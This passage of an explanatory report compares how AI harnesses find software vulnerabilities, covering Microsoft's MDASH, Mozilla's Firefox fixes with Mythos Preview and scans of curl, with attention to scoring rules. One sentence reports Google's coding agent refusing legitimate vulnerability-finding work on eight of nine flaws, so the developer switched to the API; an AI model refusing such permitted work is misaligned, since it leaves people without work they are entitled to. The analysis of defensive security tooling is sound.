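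No model did better in a coding agent than in the basic harness, and a couple did worse. The coding agents also took longer and used more tokens. GPT-5.5 found four of the nine flaws using the basic harness, so a better harness had room to improve the result.

With one run per flaw, the test could easily miss a moderate difference. Both harnesses it compares are generic, and neither divides a project among agents or checks findings in stages. The result suggests only that a coding agent's extra features add little once someone has chosen the file.

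A harness can also prevent a model from attempting a task. Google's coding agent refused the task for eight of the nine flaws, so the developer had to use Gemini through Google's API instead.

### Microsoft's MDASH

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's example. It introduces MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialised agents, and argues that the harness accounts for most of the system's performance. Some of MDASH's developers came from Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's contest.

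MDASH has five stages. It studies the code and its past changes, has specialist agents look for flaws, has other agents argue for and against each finding, merges duplicates, and tries to build an input that triggers the flaw. Different models do different jobs. Experts can also add plugins with knowledge that a model is unlikely to have. One plugin uses the format of a Windows log file to build test files that reach the suspected code.

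The system found 16 vulnerabilities in Windows that Microsoft listed in May 2026, four of them critical. It also found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in a private test program, with no false positives. Because the program was private, the system could not have relied on memorised answers. A plain coding agent's score on the same program would help show how much the harness contributed, but Microsoft did not publish one.

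MDASH's results on older flaws are harder to interpret. It found 96% of 28 past vulnerabilities in one Windows component and all seven in another, but Microsoft built the specialist agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their fixes. If it studied these 35, the test partly measured how well the agents fitted known examples.

On CyberGym, MDASH scored 88.45% in May with publicly available models, about five points above the next entry. The benchmark has 1,507 tasks, so this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Microsoft interprets it as evidence that the harness contributes substantially. That is plausible, since the next score, 83.1%, matches the one Anthropic reported for the more restricted Mythos Preview. But Microsoft didn't report what its models scored in a simple harness, and MDASH combines several models and many agents, so the harness's effect is unknown.

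CyberGym also gives the system a description of each flaw, so it tests reproduction more than discovery. MDASH, though an elaborate harness, still depended heavily on these descriptions to locate the flaw. In 82% of the cases where it searched the wrong part of the code, the description was vague and named no function or file.

#### How the scoring rule changes the result

An August update by Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, gives three scores for a newer version of the system:

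| What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|
| An input causes any crash, even from a different flaw | 96% |
| At least one of several inputs triggers the intended flaw | 90.4% |
| The one input that the system finally submits triggers the intended flaw | 86.3% |

The choice of scoring rule changes MDASH's score by almost ten points, about twice its lead in May. Microsoft's announcement compared the 96% with scores of 83.2% to 85.6% for four other systems. If the other systems' scores stay the same under the strictest rule, MDASH leads the best of them by less than one point. Georgia Tech's *Taesoo Kim in Tech Times* had reported 96.55% for MDASH in June, close to the score under the most lenient rule.

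The update's evidence for the harness is stronger on cost. Microsoft's small security model handles up to 90% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 handles the hardest ones. Suleyman and Gallot report that this split costs half as much as the best previous combination of models in MDASH. A harness that sends every task to one large model can't save money this way.

### 271 bugs in Firefox

Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 security bugs, which it fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating is based on signs such as certain memory errors and does not mean that anyone had built a working attack.

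Mozilla's earlier experiments, in which models such as GPT-4 only read the code, produced too many false positives to be practical. Its new harness uses the company's existing fuzzing infrastructure and lets an agent build and run test cases. Many copies of the agent work in parallel, each on one file. Other parts of the pipeline choose targets, remove duplicates and track each bug until engineers fix it.

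The core instruction is still as simple as Anthropic's: there is a bug in this part of the code, so find it and build a test case. Mozilla thinks the harness could work for other projects, but the pipeline around it has to fit each project's code and procedures.

Mozilla started with Opus 4.6 and had already found many vulnerabilities before it switched to Mythos. It made 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mozilla was also expanding and improving the pipeline over this period, so the new model should not be credited with the whole increase. Mozilla attributes the rise to large improvements in both the models and the techniques for using them.

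The April total also includes 41 bugs reported by outsiders and 111 others that Mozilla found internally. Roughly a third of the 111, or about 37, came from the same pipeline with other models. Mozilla doesn't say how much it ran each model, so comparing 271 with 37 doesn't measure the models' relative ability.

### One vulnerability in curl

Mythos found far less in curl, a data transfer program and library that runs on billions of devices. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, never got direct access to the model, but someone with access ran a scan for him. According to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), the scan covered 178,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

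Curl's security team accepted one of the five reported vulnerabilities, which was of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with very few false positives.

The method was fairly simple. Subagents read files in parallel, and the main session reread the source code to check each candidate. Running the program, as Mozilla's agents do, might not have ruled out the three mistaken reports, because the behaviour they described was real but intended.

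Curl was also an unusually hard target. Other AI tools, including AISLE's, had led to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos was searching for what they had missed. Stenberg saw no evidence that it found more advanced flaws than those tools had. But curl had more vulnerabilities than the one Mythos found. By late May, his team had confirmed twelve for the next release, most of which must have come from other reports.

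A newer scan found more problems but had a similar weakness. In November, Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported on an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects with a model the company does not appear to name. It reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, each with a way to reproduce it. The maintainers classified them as follows:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 5 |
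| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner correctly identified a problem in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), but only 11% of the cases were vulnerabilities by curl's standards. Curl had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, which explains part of the gap. The completely wrong report recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the flaw it warned about.
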